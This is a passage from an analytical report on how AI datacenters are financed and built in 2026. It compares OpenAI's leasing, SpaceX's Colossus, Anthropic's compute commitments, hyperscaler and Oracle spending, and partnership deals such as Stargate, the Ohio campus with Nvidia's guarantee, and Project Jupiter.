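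Malone had left by late August, after about 17 months. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* reports that OpenAI had not named a successor, and finds no public evidence linking the leadership changes to the company's plans to go public. By then OpenAI was combining leased capacity, partner-developed sites and some large projects of its own.

### What OpenAI owns at the end of 2026

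OpenAI does not appear to own and operate any large running datacenter. According to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which cites The Information's review of OpenAI's accounts, the company had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March 2026, and had spent only $46 million on capital expenditure in the previous three months. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $46 million would buy about 1 MW of campus. OpenAI's purchase commitments, which do not count as debt, came to around $665 billion, mostly to rent compute.

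OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene, which runs on Oracle's cloud. According to draft documents for SB Energy's share sale, described in The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, OpenAI also signed 17 leases for about 8 GW with SB Energy, its landlord at Ports Pike, which did not yet have a datacenter in operation.

Project Camellia, in Effingham County, Georgia, comes closest to being OpenAI's own campus. Spiess's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia* describes it as separate from Stargate. OpenAI itself signed the 25-year electricity agreement with Georgia Power. The site should receive up to 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, and OpenAI agreed to cut its demand by up to 1 GW when the grid is under strain. CBS News' *OpenAI is bringing a massive AI data center to Georgia* reports that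 an independent firm will publish an annual audit of OpenAI's promises to the county.

Even there, OpenAI may not end up as the owner. Katti said it was looking for partners to help finance and develop the campus and might operate part of the site itself, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg report. He expected the project to cost more than $30 billion. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, because at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, 3.2 GW would cost about $42 billion for buildings and power works and another $90 billion for computing equipment.

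OpenAI's November promises cover only campuses that it owns and operates, so at first they may apply only to Georgia. If partners take ownership there, residents will depend on the electricity agreement and the local commitments, which apply regardless of who owns the campus. Bass reports that some of the November promises came from the Georgia project. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that public opposition might delay some of the company's projects.

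### SpaceX builds, then rents to a rival

xAI went about it differently. In 2024 it put its first 100,000 Nvidia chips into Colossus, a datacenter in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The company said the work took 122 days, and that it doubled the number of chips in another 92. The 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for an American project assume a new building on open land, whereas xAI started with an empty factory. Its early use of gas turbines without formal air permits also saved time, but a more cautious company, or one with more to lose in the local courts, might not take that risk. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the company's second site, was the largest AI datacenter in operation, at 946 MW.

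The wider company, SpaceX, made it easier to continue at that pace. It has a rocket and satellite business, and its first public share sale in June 2026 raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares the banks sold (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). If SpaceX spent all of that on datacenters, it could build about 2 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. It also finances some of its chips through leases. Few AI developers have a parent company like this, so Colossus is better evidence of what a rich conglomerate can do than of what an independent developer can.

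SpaceX now rents much of this capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own Grok models. The first deal, which SpaceX disclosed before its share sale, covered more than 220,000 chips and over 300 MW for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Later deals raised the monthly payment to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, and the total to as much as $120.5 billion. SpaceX has in effect become a cloud company as well as a developer. It may have built more capacity than its own models needed, or found that renting out chips paid better than using them. Either way, it solved the problem of having only one customer by selling to a competitor that was desperate for compute.

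SpaceX also plans to make chips at a factory called Terafab. This would take the single-developer model further than even the largest cloud companies have, since Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on outside manufacturers to make them. If Terafab worked, SpaceX would no longer have to wait for other companies to supply its chips. But a chip factory is far more specialised than a datacenter, and SpaceX has no record of making advanced processors. Its crews installed other companies' chips quickly at Colossus, but that is little evidence that they could manufacture them.

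### Anthropic's bet on other people's datacenters

Anthropic began on a small scale, relying on its investors' datacenters instead of directing its own buildout. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, which then spent much of the money on their clouds. Demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, later outgrew the compute Anthropic had ordered. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The New York Times' DealBook Summit that how much computing power a developer needs had become a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that some mistake was hard to avoid, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

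Amodei's point follows from the fact that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Its quarterly revenue rose about 30-fold in five quarters, from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and nobody could have forecast that with certainty. Suppose a developer's need for compute grows in line with its revenue. If it orders for a 30-fold rise and gets a tenfold one, it must pay for three times the capacity it can use with a third of the revenue it expected. If it orders for a tenfold rise and gets a 30-fold one, it must turn customers away. Because ordering too much can bankrupt a company, while ordering too little loses it sales, there is a good case for ordering less than the most optimistic forecast calls for.

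OpenAI took the opposite view, arguing in its April statement that demand was growing so fast that the "only responsible way to meet it is to build more compute, faster". The first half of 2026 supported OpenAI on this point, since Anthropic ran short of compute and had to pay more to get it at short notice. But OpenAI's experience in 2025 supports Amodei, because it had announced more than its lenders were willing to finance.

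Anthropic then increased its spending commitments far more than its chief executive's argument would suggest. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that leases and later deals brought the total to $900.9 billion in Anthropic's 10 November filing, with payments running through 2045. The table lists the contracts that Anthropic described in its October prospectus, using Tom's Hardware's figures.

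| Supplier | What it supplies | Amount ($ billion) | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google-designed chips, on lease | 161.2 | Five years from delivery | Only on default |
| Google and others | More Google-designed chips | 125 to 150 | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
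| Google | Google-designed chips | At least 114.5 | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's own chips | At least 110 | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity with Nvidia chips | At least 44.9 | 2033 | Only for breach or late delivery |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
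| Lambda | Nvidia chips | 41.3 | 2034 | Mostly only if Lambda fails to secure its site or deliver |
| AMD | AMD chips | Over 20 | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Using four kinds of chip gives Anthropic some of the independence that ownership would. The company wrote its own software to distribute jobs among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, so it can threaten to move work when a supplier raises its prices. The threat is weaker than it looks in the table, because Google also designs the chips in the Broadcom leases, and Anthropic has to pay its Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums whether or not it uses the capacity.

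Anthropic is moving partway towards its own infrastructure under the name Anthropic Direct. It will procure chips, mainly through Broadcom, and put them in rented datacenters where partners supply the land and power and run the buildings. For some sites, Anthropic set up a platform called Theseus Infrastructure with the investment firm Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. According to their joint announcement, Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the platform and put up most of the equity for each project, and Anthropic will be the anchor tenant. Anthropic will not own many of the chips either. A new company with $63 billion from banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

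This leaves Anthropic with very few assets. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, solo 482 milioni di capex ma 782 miliardi di leasing*. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that buys about 12 MW. People who know Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 GW by the end of the year. Anthropic chooses the chips, decides how much to order and uses the resulting capacity, so it fills the planner's role about as fully as SpaceX does, but it owns little of what it plans.

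Renting this way does not remove the risk that demand falls short. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), while most of its own payments are fixed. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so its revenue would have to grow by about half to cover those five deals alone.

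Anthropic has time to try directing its own buildout. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its November share sale. That sale and a private placement raised another $107.3 billion, some of it for existing shareholders. OpenAI had nothing comparable to show lenders when it wanted to build for itself.

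Ending the SpaceX contract would be Anthropic's easiest way to cut costs if demand is lower than expected. The rent, $3.1 billion a month, would equal 55 percent of third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic can stop paying it with 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX can end the contract on the same terms. If demand for Grok rose sharply, or a cloud customer offered to pay more, Anthropic could lose that capacity within three months and would have to replace it when most suppliers have already sold theirs.

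## Should the established cloud companies lead?

Hyperscalers are the default builders because they supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and Amazon and Google were running large datacenters long before either developer existed. But by late 2026, Alphabet and Meta were spending more than their operations brought in, and Oracle, which has the least cash of the group, had signed one of the largest contracts.

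### Why they build by default

An established company can pay for a datacenter out of businesses that have little to do with selling AI models. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even after a 25 percent fall in profit, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Oracle is much smaller, but its customers paid it $19.8 billion for software support in the year to 31 May 2026, more than four times its interest bill (Oracle, 2026). Income like this lets a company start on a site before any customer has signed for it.

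These companies also have a long record of building datacenters, which developers lack. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and competitors have hired people who learned the business there, including Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, who was an engineer at Amazon and its cloud division until 2014. Experience with ordinary cloud datacenters only partly carries over to AI campuses, but buying land, negotiating with utilities and running a site around the clock are much the same for both.

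Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which matters because computing equipment makes up two-thirds of a campus's cost. A company with its own design keeps part of the profit Nvidia would have made and has chips to install when Nvidia's are scarce. It still has to compete for capacity in other companies' chip factories.

Unlike a single developer, most hyperscalers also have other uses for idle chips. Google can switch its chips between search, its Gemini models and outside customers. Bloomberg noted in *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* (October 2025) that Meta's spending could be riskier than Microsoft's or Google's because Meta was not a major cloud provider. This flexibility helps most when one customer fails while others are still waiting for chips. It helps much less in a general glut, when Google's own products would also need fewer chips.

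### What they spend and what they earn

In October 2026, Fortune put planned capital expenditure for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the financial year that ended in May and expects to spend up to $95 billion in the current one, of which customers should repay $20 billion to $25 billion, according to CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*.

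The usual test of whether a company can afford this spending by itself is free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first negative quarter in 22 years as a public company, and negative $9.1 billion in the third. Stanciuc reports that Meta's has also turned negative. Microsoft's was still positive in October, and higher than analysts had expected.

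Alphabet's deficit is small next to its spending. If it spreads $200 billion evenly over the year, it spends about $50 billion a quarter, and its operations still covered more than four-fifths of that in the third quarter. It also remains very profitable, because its accounts spread the cost of a server over several years even though it pays for the server upfront. It could shrink the deficit fairly quickly by ordering fewer servers, which account for about 60 percent of its 2026 spending, according to S&P Global (2026). A company can usually cut server orders faster than it can abandon a half-built site.

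Still, the deficits weaken the claim that incumbents can pay for themselves. A company that covers all its own spending can decide alone how much to build, but one that covers four-fifths has to draw down its savings or persuade lenders and new shareholders. Alphabet and Meta have both made very large share sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Oracle Is Near $10 Billion Share Sale At 11% Discount*. Alphabet also plans to spend significantly more in 2027, and one investment officer told Reuters that $300 billion could scare the market. If Alphabet spent that much while its operations kept bringing in cash at the third-quarter rate, it would fall roughly $135 billion short for the year, although its cloud business is growing fast enough to close part of the gap.

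### How their strategies differ

Google relies more on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), than any other hyperscaler does, and in 2026 it began to book revenue from selling complete TPU systems to other companies. This lets Google supply compute in buildings that somebody else finances, as it does through the Broadcom leases with Anthropic. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its backlog of signed contracts reached $561 billion. But the chip business needs cash up front, and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned that building up a stock of TPUs would put more pressure on free cash flow. Google is also short of capacity, so it is renting from other cloud providers. This costs more than running its own machines, and Google expects it to reduce profit margins.

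Microsoft has left more of the building to others. OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion, used only Microsoft's cloud for years before turning to Oracle in 2025. Microsoft therefore avoided building several gigawatts for one customer that was losing money, and it later took over capacity at two sites planned for OpenAI. Its spending has also grown more slowly than Alphabet's. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $140 billion, and its plan for 2026 is only about a fifth higher. Alphabet's plan for 2026 is more than double its 2025 spending, which was at most $93 billion. The comparison is rough because companies count leases differently. Microsoft's caution helps explain why it still has spare cash, but it also left customers waiting. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, admitted in October 2025 that she had expected Microsoft to catch up with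 demand and that it had not.

Amazon's main AI project is its work for Anthropic, which uses Amazon-designed chips. The Indiana campus is among the best evidence that an incumbent can build quickly for a developer. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon come to about $11 billion a year if it spreads them evenly through 2036. That is 5 percent of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026, so Amazon could survive losing this customer. But Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a tenant and the value of its investment at the same time.

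Meta builds datacenters mainly for its own advertising business and AI products. It also rents capacity at Hyperion and from Oracle, which has a major deal to build datacenters for it. Meta has no large cloud business to resell spare capacity, so its main protection is the right to stop renting, which at Hyperion comes with a guarantee to the owners. In October 2025 its shares fell by as much as 14 percent after it warned that spending would grow significantly faster in 2026, although it had also reported a $16 billion tax charge.

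### Oracle builds with other people's money

Oracle tried to catch up with the larger clouds by taking on a customer they had not fully served. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in TechRadar's *OpenAI commits $300 billion to Oracle in massive five-year deal*. The contract needs 4.5 GW of capacity. The price, which comes from the Journal rather than Oracle, averages about $60 billion a year, well above the roughly $36 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026.

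If OpenAI pays, the contract could be very profitable. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computing equipment for 4.5 GW would cost about $126 billion. That would leave $174 billion over five years for rent, electricity, staff, interest and profit. The equipment would wear out around the time the contract ended.

The buildings are a bigger problem, because Oracle rents them for much longer. At the end of May 2026 it had agreed to $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, almost all for datacenters and running for 15 to 19 years. Not all of this space is for OpenAI, but if Oracle leases a site at a constant rent to serve one five-year contract, it will still owe two-thirds to three-quarters of the rent when the contract ends. Oracle warns investors that its lease terms typically do not match its customer contracts, and that it might be unable to find another use for the space on acceptable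 terms.

The table combines figures from Oracle's annual report and its September 2026 results. The end-of-August debt figure comes from CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Capital expenditure for the latest quarter is calculated from the other two cash figures.

| Oracle, $ billion | Year to May 2025 | Year to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
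| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 | About 28 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5 |
| Debt at end of period | 92.6 | 129.5 | 125.3 |
| Backlog at end of period | 138 | 638 | 664 |

Oracle's backlog equals about eight and a half years of its total revenue at the latest quarterly rate, whereas Google Cloud's equals about four and a half years of its own revenue. If the whole OpenAI contract is in Oracle's backlog, OpenAI, which is losing money, accounts for about 45 percent of it. No customer provided as much as 10 percent of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, so current results barely show this dependence. Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak by May 2028, but more than half of the backlog it reported in May will become revenue only after May 2029.

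Until then Oracle has had to raise cash from investors. In the year to May 2026 it sold $43 billion of notes and $5 billion of preferred stock. In its June 2026 results, Oracle said it planned to raise about $40 billion in the current financial year and did not expect to issue more debt before 2027. By September it had raised $20 billion of that by selling ordinary shares. In its investor-day announcement on 28 October (Oracle, 2026), it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030. Five days later it raised the full amount, half in shares and half in notes. The year's total matched the June plan, but Oracle issued the debt sooner than it had told investors to expect.

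The terms were expensive. The new notes pay from 7 percent, for those due in 2029, to 8.65 percent, for those due in 2046, according to Oracle's (2026) pricing announcement. Notes that Oracle sold in February, due in the same years, pay 4.55 and 6.55 percent. Interest on the new notes will come to about $777 million a year. Oracle sold the shares at 11.2 percent below the previous Friday's price, and the stock had already lost about 39 percent since January, according to Business Standard's *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales*. TradingPedia's *Oracle Shares Under Pressure After Discounted Raise* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's rates the notes Baa2, two steps above junk, with a negative outlook. Investors still sought to buy far more than Oracle was offering.

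On 20 November Oracle declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. But Oracle does not yet hold all the cash. It had about $36 billion at the end of August and raised almost $20 billion in November, while its capital expenditure could reach $95 billion this financial year, with another year of heavy spending to follow. The rest has to come from its operations, customers and suppliers.

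By June, customers had already prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts. In March, Doug Kehring, then Oracle's finance chief, had described the idea as the "uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements", as Fortune (2026) reported. The suppliers' share is vendor financing, in which they lend Oracle money or let it pay later, and Oracle's own measure of net debt counts this as debt. The $20 billion limit also excludes refinancing, and about $17 billion of Oracle's existing debt falls due by May 2028, only months after the company expects its free cash flow to turn positive. So the plan can work without another share sale, but only if OpenAI and the other large customers pay on time.

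Oracle's record on delivery is much better than its finances. Between June and August it added 850 MW, slightly less than the nearly 1 GW Magouyrk had forecast but almost as much as the total capacity of Colossus 2. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, which Oracle describes as nearly complete, and the next campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, has all its permits. Oracle plans to add 7 GW more and pass 10 GW in total by the end of May 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Forecasts $30B Cash Flow By FY29, Helping Calm AI Capex Concerns*. That would require adding about 1 GW every quarter, more than it added from June to August.

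### Would they build enough, and for whom?

A hyperscaler that sells compute to AI developers also competes with most of them, so it has a reason to serve its own products first when chips are scarce. Outsiders cannot see in any detail how Microsoft or Google divides chips between its own teams and its customers.

The largest deals so far suggest that the hyperscalers would rather have the revenue than keep capacity from competitors. Google has signed long contracts to supply Anthropic with chips, although Anthropic's models compete directly with Gemini and Google is short of capacity. Google benefits because Anthropic's orders spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips, and because it owns part of Anthropic. It would have neither reason to supply a small developer without a long contract, which would probably be the first to wait when capacity is short.

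Incumbents do not appear to be deliberately building too little, although they have a reason to, because scarce compute keeps prices high. The five hyperscalers nearly doubled their capital expenditure in 2026, and Alphabet accepts lower margins to rent capacity that it cannot build in time. The companies say that supply limits them. Oracle reports that demand for its AI cloud is growing faster than supply, and its annual report lists power, permitted sites, chips and memory among the things it may be unable to get.

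Pressure from shareholders is a more plausible cause of underbuilding. On 28 October Alphabet's shares fell 10 percent in after-hours trading when it reported a larger cash deficit and weaker advertising sales than investors had expected. Microsoft's shares rose more than 5 percent the same evening on its positive free cash flow, and Oracle's gained about 11 percent that day on its promise to limit fundraising. None of these companies has cut its plans in response, and Alphabet confirmed it would spend more in 2027, but each now has a clear financial reason to be careful.

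Competition limits the damage that one cautious company can do. When Microsoft did not supply all the capacity OpenAI wanted, OpenAI got the rest from Oracle. But this depended on Oracle's willingness to borrow heavily for a customer that was losing money. Oracle has now promised to raise no more money through fiscal 2030 except to refinance old debt, and it paid at least 7 percent interest on its latest borrowing. If the richer hyperscalers held back again, a developer might have to find another builder willing to take that risk.

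## What happens when several firms divide the work?

A developer that can neither pay for a campus nor get a hyperscaler to build one can still bring several firms together to do it. One firm owns the site, another signs a long lease, lenders supply most of the money, and a company with better credit than the tenant may guarantee part of the debt. Together they have capital and skills that none has alone, but they also depend on one another for decades after spending the money, which gives each of them chances to demand better terms from the rest.

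### The hold-up problem

Economists call this hold-up, and Oliver Williamson gave the best-known account of it. Before a firm makes a specialised investment, it can choose among many partners. Afterwards the investment is worth much less with any other partner, so the firm depends on the one it chose, and that partner can demand new terms.

Suppose a landlord spends $13 billion, the amount Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply, on buildings and power for a 1 GW campus and fits it out for one tenant. The agreed rent would just repay the $13 billion, but the best rent from any other tenant would be worth $9 billion. Once the campus is built, the tenant can threaten to leave unless it gets a discount, and the landlord is better off accepting any discount worth less than $4 billion. A landlord who expects this will charge more at the start, put up a more standard building or not build at all.

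Landlords can do the same to tenants. The tenant would put about $28 billion of computing equipment into that campus, and the equipment loses about $5.6 billion in value a year. If finding another building with power took a year, the landlord could extract much of that $5.6 billion before letting the tenant move in. Landlords have more bargaining power while compute is scarce, but a glut would shift it to tenants.

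Firms protect themselves with long contracts, guarantees and stakes in one another. Williamson thought that the more specialised the asset, the stronger the case for a single owner. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart added in the 1980s that no contract covers every event, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. They argued that the party whose investment matters most should have that right. A 20-year datacenter lease will outlast four or five generations of chips, and nobody can write terms today for the racks of 2040, so control over a campus's design can be worth more than a share of its equity.

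### Stargate, from company to label

Stargate began as a plan for a single company. Its partners at the White House launch in January 2025 were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức. Press reports at the time said that SoftBank, which was to handle the finances, and OpenAI, which was to run operations, would each put in $19 billion, and that OpenAI would hold 40 percent of the venture. Together they would have covered 38 percent of the first $100 billion.

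This division did not settle who would control a site when the firm raising the money and the firm using the building disagreed. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes a long dispute over a 1 GW site in Texas. OpenAI brought in SoftBank after its own plan to build stalled, and both then wanted control. They eventually agreed that SoftBank would own and develop the site, while OpenAI would control its design and take a long lease. In August 2025 SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, blamed Stargate's delays on long negotiations and decisions about locations, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

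The compromise gave OpenAI the decisions that matter most to a developer and left SoftBank paying for a building made to one customer's design. SoftBank's position weakened further at Milam County, Texas, probably the same site. SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing it, gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy SB Energy shares on set terms, in return for OpenAI becoming the main tenant. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy will record their cost as a reduction in OpenAI's rent. The warrants may also protect SB Energy against hold-up, though at a high price, because a tenant that stands to own part of its landlord has less reason to demand better terms later.

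Stargate began as a company, but by September 2025 OpenAI was using the name for almost all its chip and datacenter work, except its work with Microsoft and some others, OpenAI executives told Reuters. That month OpenAI and its partners announced nearly 7 GW of capacity, at a planned cost of more than $400 billion. The total included Abilene, which Oracle and the developer Crusoe had started months before Stargate existed, and capacity from the neocloud CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

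At the end of 2026, it is even less clear which projects the name Stargate covers. Press reports treat Oracle's New Mexico campus as part of Stargate, but OpenAI and Nvidia did not use the name when they announced the much larger Ohio campus in August. Outsiders cannot check whether Stargate has met its $500 billion target, because the partners can choose which projects to count.

The simpler partnerships inside Stargate have done better than the more ambitious one. OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe got Abilene running quickly through a chain of two-party contracts. SoftBank's two sites, in Milam County and in Lordstown, Ohio, were meant to be able to reach 1.5 GW by about March 2027. SB Energy had about 0.8 GW under construction and none in operation when it last updated the filing for its share sale, according to the investor-research service Quartr.

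### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's 20-year lease from SB Energy at Ports Pike covers about 8 GW, counting only the computing equipment, and the campus needs around 10 GW of new power plants. The first 800 MW should open in 2028 using mostly existing grid equipment, and construction will continue until 2032.

SB Energy is small for such a job. It started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and moved into datacenters only in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $140 million, nearly all from renewable energy, while its datacenter contracts are worth more than $400 billion, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Neither SB Energy nor OpenAI has an investment-grade credit rating to support its borrowing.

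Nvidia supplies the credit instead. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has already paid that money, and has promised to invest about the same amount again if SB Energy raises enough in a public share sale. SB Energy may put off the sale until next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

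In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips for that part of the campus, with limited exceptions. This is a real loss of control for OpenAI, which has designed its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom. OpenAI is discussing putting about 300 MW of Jalapeno chips in another SB Energy datacenter, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. The report, which Reuters could not verify, says lenders want interest in the high teens to finance the plan. Oracle paid at most 8.65 percent in November. Lenders may be charging for the risk of the chips as well as the tenant, but the gap gives some idea of how much a strong guarantor can lower the interest rate.

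Governments contribute land, permits and power plants. The campus includes part of a former uranium enrichment plant, one of 16 federal sites the Energy Department had listed for datacenters, according to Newsday. Most of the land is private. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, SB Energy asked Washington to manage the Army Corps of Engineers' permits for about 2,700 acres beside the federal site. FAST-41 is a federal programme that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes a timetable for them, but does not waive any law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Energy Secretary Chris Wright have been deeply involved, according to *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

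SB Energy plans to use $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 GW of gas plants, according to Oladimeji's *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio* (2026). So far the developers are seeking approval for only about 2 GW. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that they hope to start building early in 2027 and begin operating in the third quarter of 2028. The utility AEP Ohio still needs state approval for a roughly 50-mile transmission line. SB Energy's later buildings cannot earn anything until these power projects are finished, because OpenAI pays rent only on completed capacity.

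### What Nvidia has promised

In July, Nvidia was considering a guarantee for the whole campus that could have reached $250 billion. Its shares fell about 4.5 percent the day reports of the plan appeared, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). The final guarantee is capped at $105 billion and covers about half of the campus. Nvidia may extend it to the rest. If it does not, OpenAI will have to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's report on SB Energy's filing.

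Nvidia also changed what it was guaranteeing, which Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, considers more important than the smaller amount. Nvidia now offers a residual value guarantee, the arrangement behind a car lease. It promises that a finished building will be worth at least a set amount if OpenAI defaults, but does not promise to pay OpenAI's rent for 20 years.

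Under the contract, Nvidia would make a large payment only after several steps. If OpenAI misses its rent, SB Energy must tell Nvidia, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease in force. OpenAI's security deposit and a reserve account cover certain costs before Nvidia does, and SB Energy must also pursue OpenAI's parent company. Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). If the new rent or the sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia.

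The exact formula is blacked out in Nvidia's published copy of the contract, but a simplified example shows who would lose what. Suppose one of the nine planned buildings costs $12 billion. SB Energy puts in $3 billion and borrows $9 billion, and Nvidia guarantees a minimum value of $10 billion. These numbers are invented, though an even split of the $105 billion would give $11.7 billion per building. Suppose OpenAI then defaults soon after the building opens, nobody else will rent it, and SB Energy sells it. The table leaves out unpaid rent, interest and legal costs.

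| $ billion | Building sells for 11 | Building sells for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the building | 1 | 6 |
| Nvidia pays | 0 | 4 |
| Lenders lose | 0 | 0 |
| SB Energy loses | 1 | 2 |
| Lenders' loss without the guarantee | 0 | 3 |
| SB Energy's loss without the guarantee | 1 | 3 |

If the price is $11 billion, Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee, because the price is above the minimum. If the price is $6 billion, Nvidia pays $4 billion, which saves the lenders $3 billion and SB Energy $1 billion. Nvidia could claim the $4 billion back from OpenAI, but OpenAI would have just defaulted on its rent and may have little to pay with.

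The building would most likely sell for only $6 billion if demand for AI compute had collapsed, and Nvidia's chip sales would then be falling too. Nvidia reportedly expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips into the first half of the campus and has discussed financing OpenAI's purchases. Nvidia earned $59.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so it can afford a bad year. Still, underwriters normally prefer to spread a risk like this among several firms, as the Omdia analyst Alan Howard points out in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

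The guarantee also has large gaps. Nvidia (2026) explained in its quarterly report that each part generally takes effect only when the lease on the building it covers begins, and that the amount should fall over the 20 years. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Until a building is finished, SB Energy and its construction lenders bear the risk.

*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) points out another clause, which lets SB Energy sell a building with its lease and keep the right to any future payment under Nvidia's guarantee. Suppose SB Energy in the example above had sold the building to a pension fund for $12 billion before the default and kept that right. The fund would lose $6 billion on the resale, and Nvidia would pay $4 billion to SB Energy, which would have lost nothing. The fund would know about the arrangement, because the buyer must sign a waiver, but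 a bank that lent to the fund would have to read the documents carefully to find out. Perera found no sign in the filings that any landlord has used the clause.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, involves a longer chain of firms. OpenAI will pay Oracle to use the computing capacity. Oracle will rent the campus from a developer owned by Blue Owl, and the developer will use the rent to repay the lenders financing the project with a loan of about $18 billion. The whole campus could cost $165 billion, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

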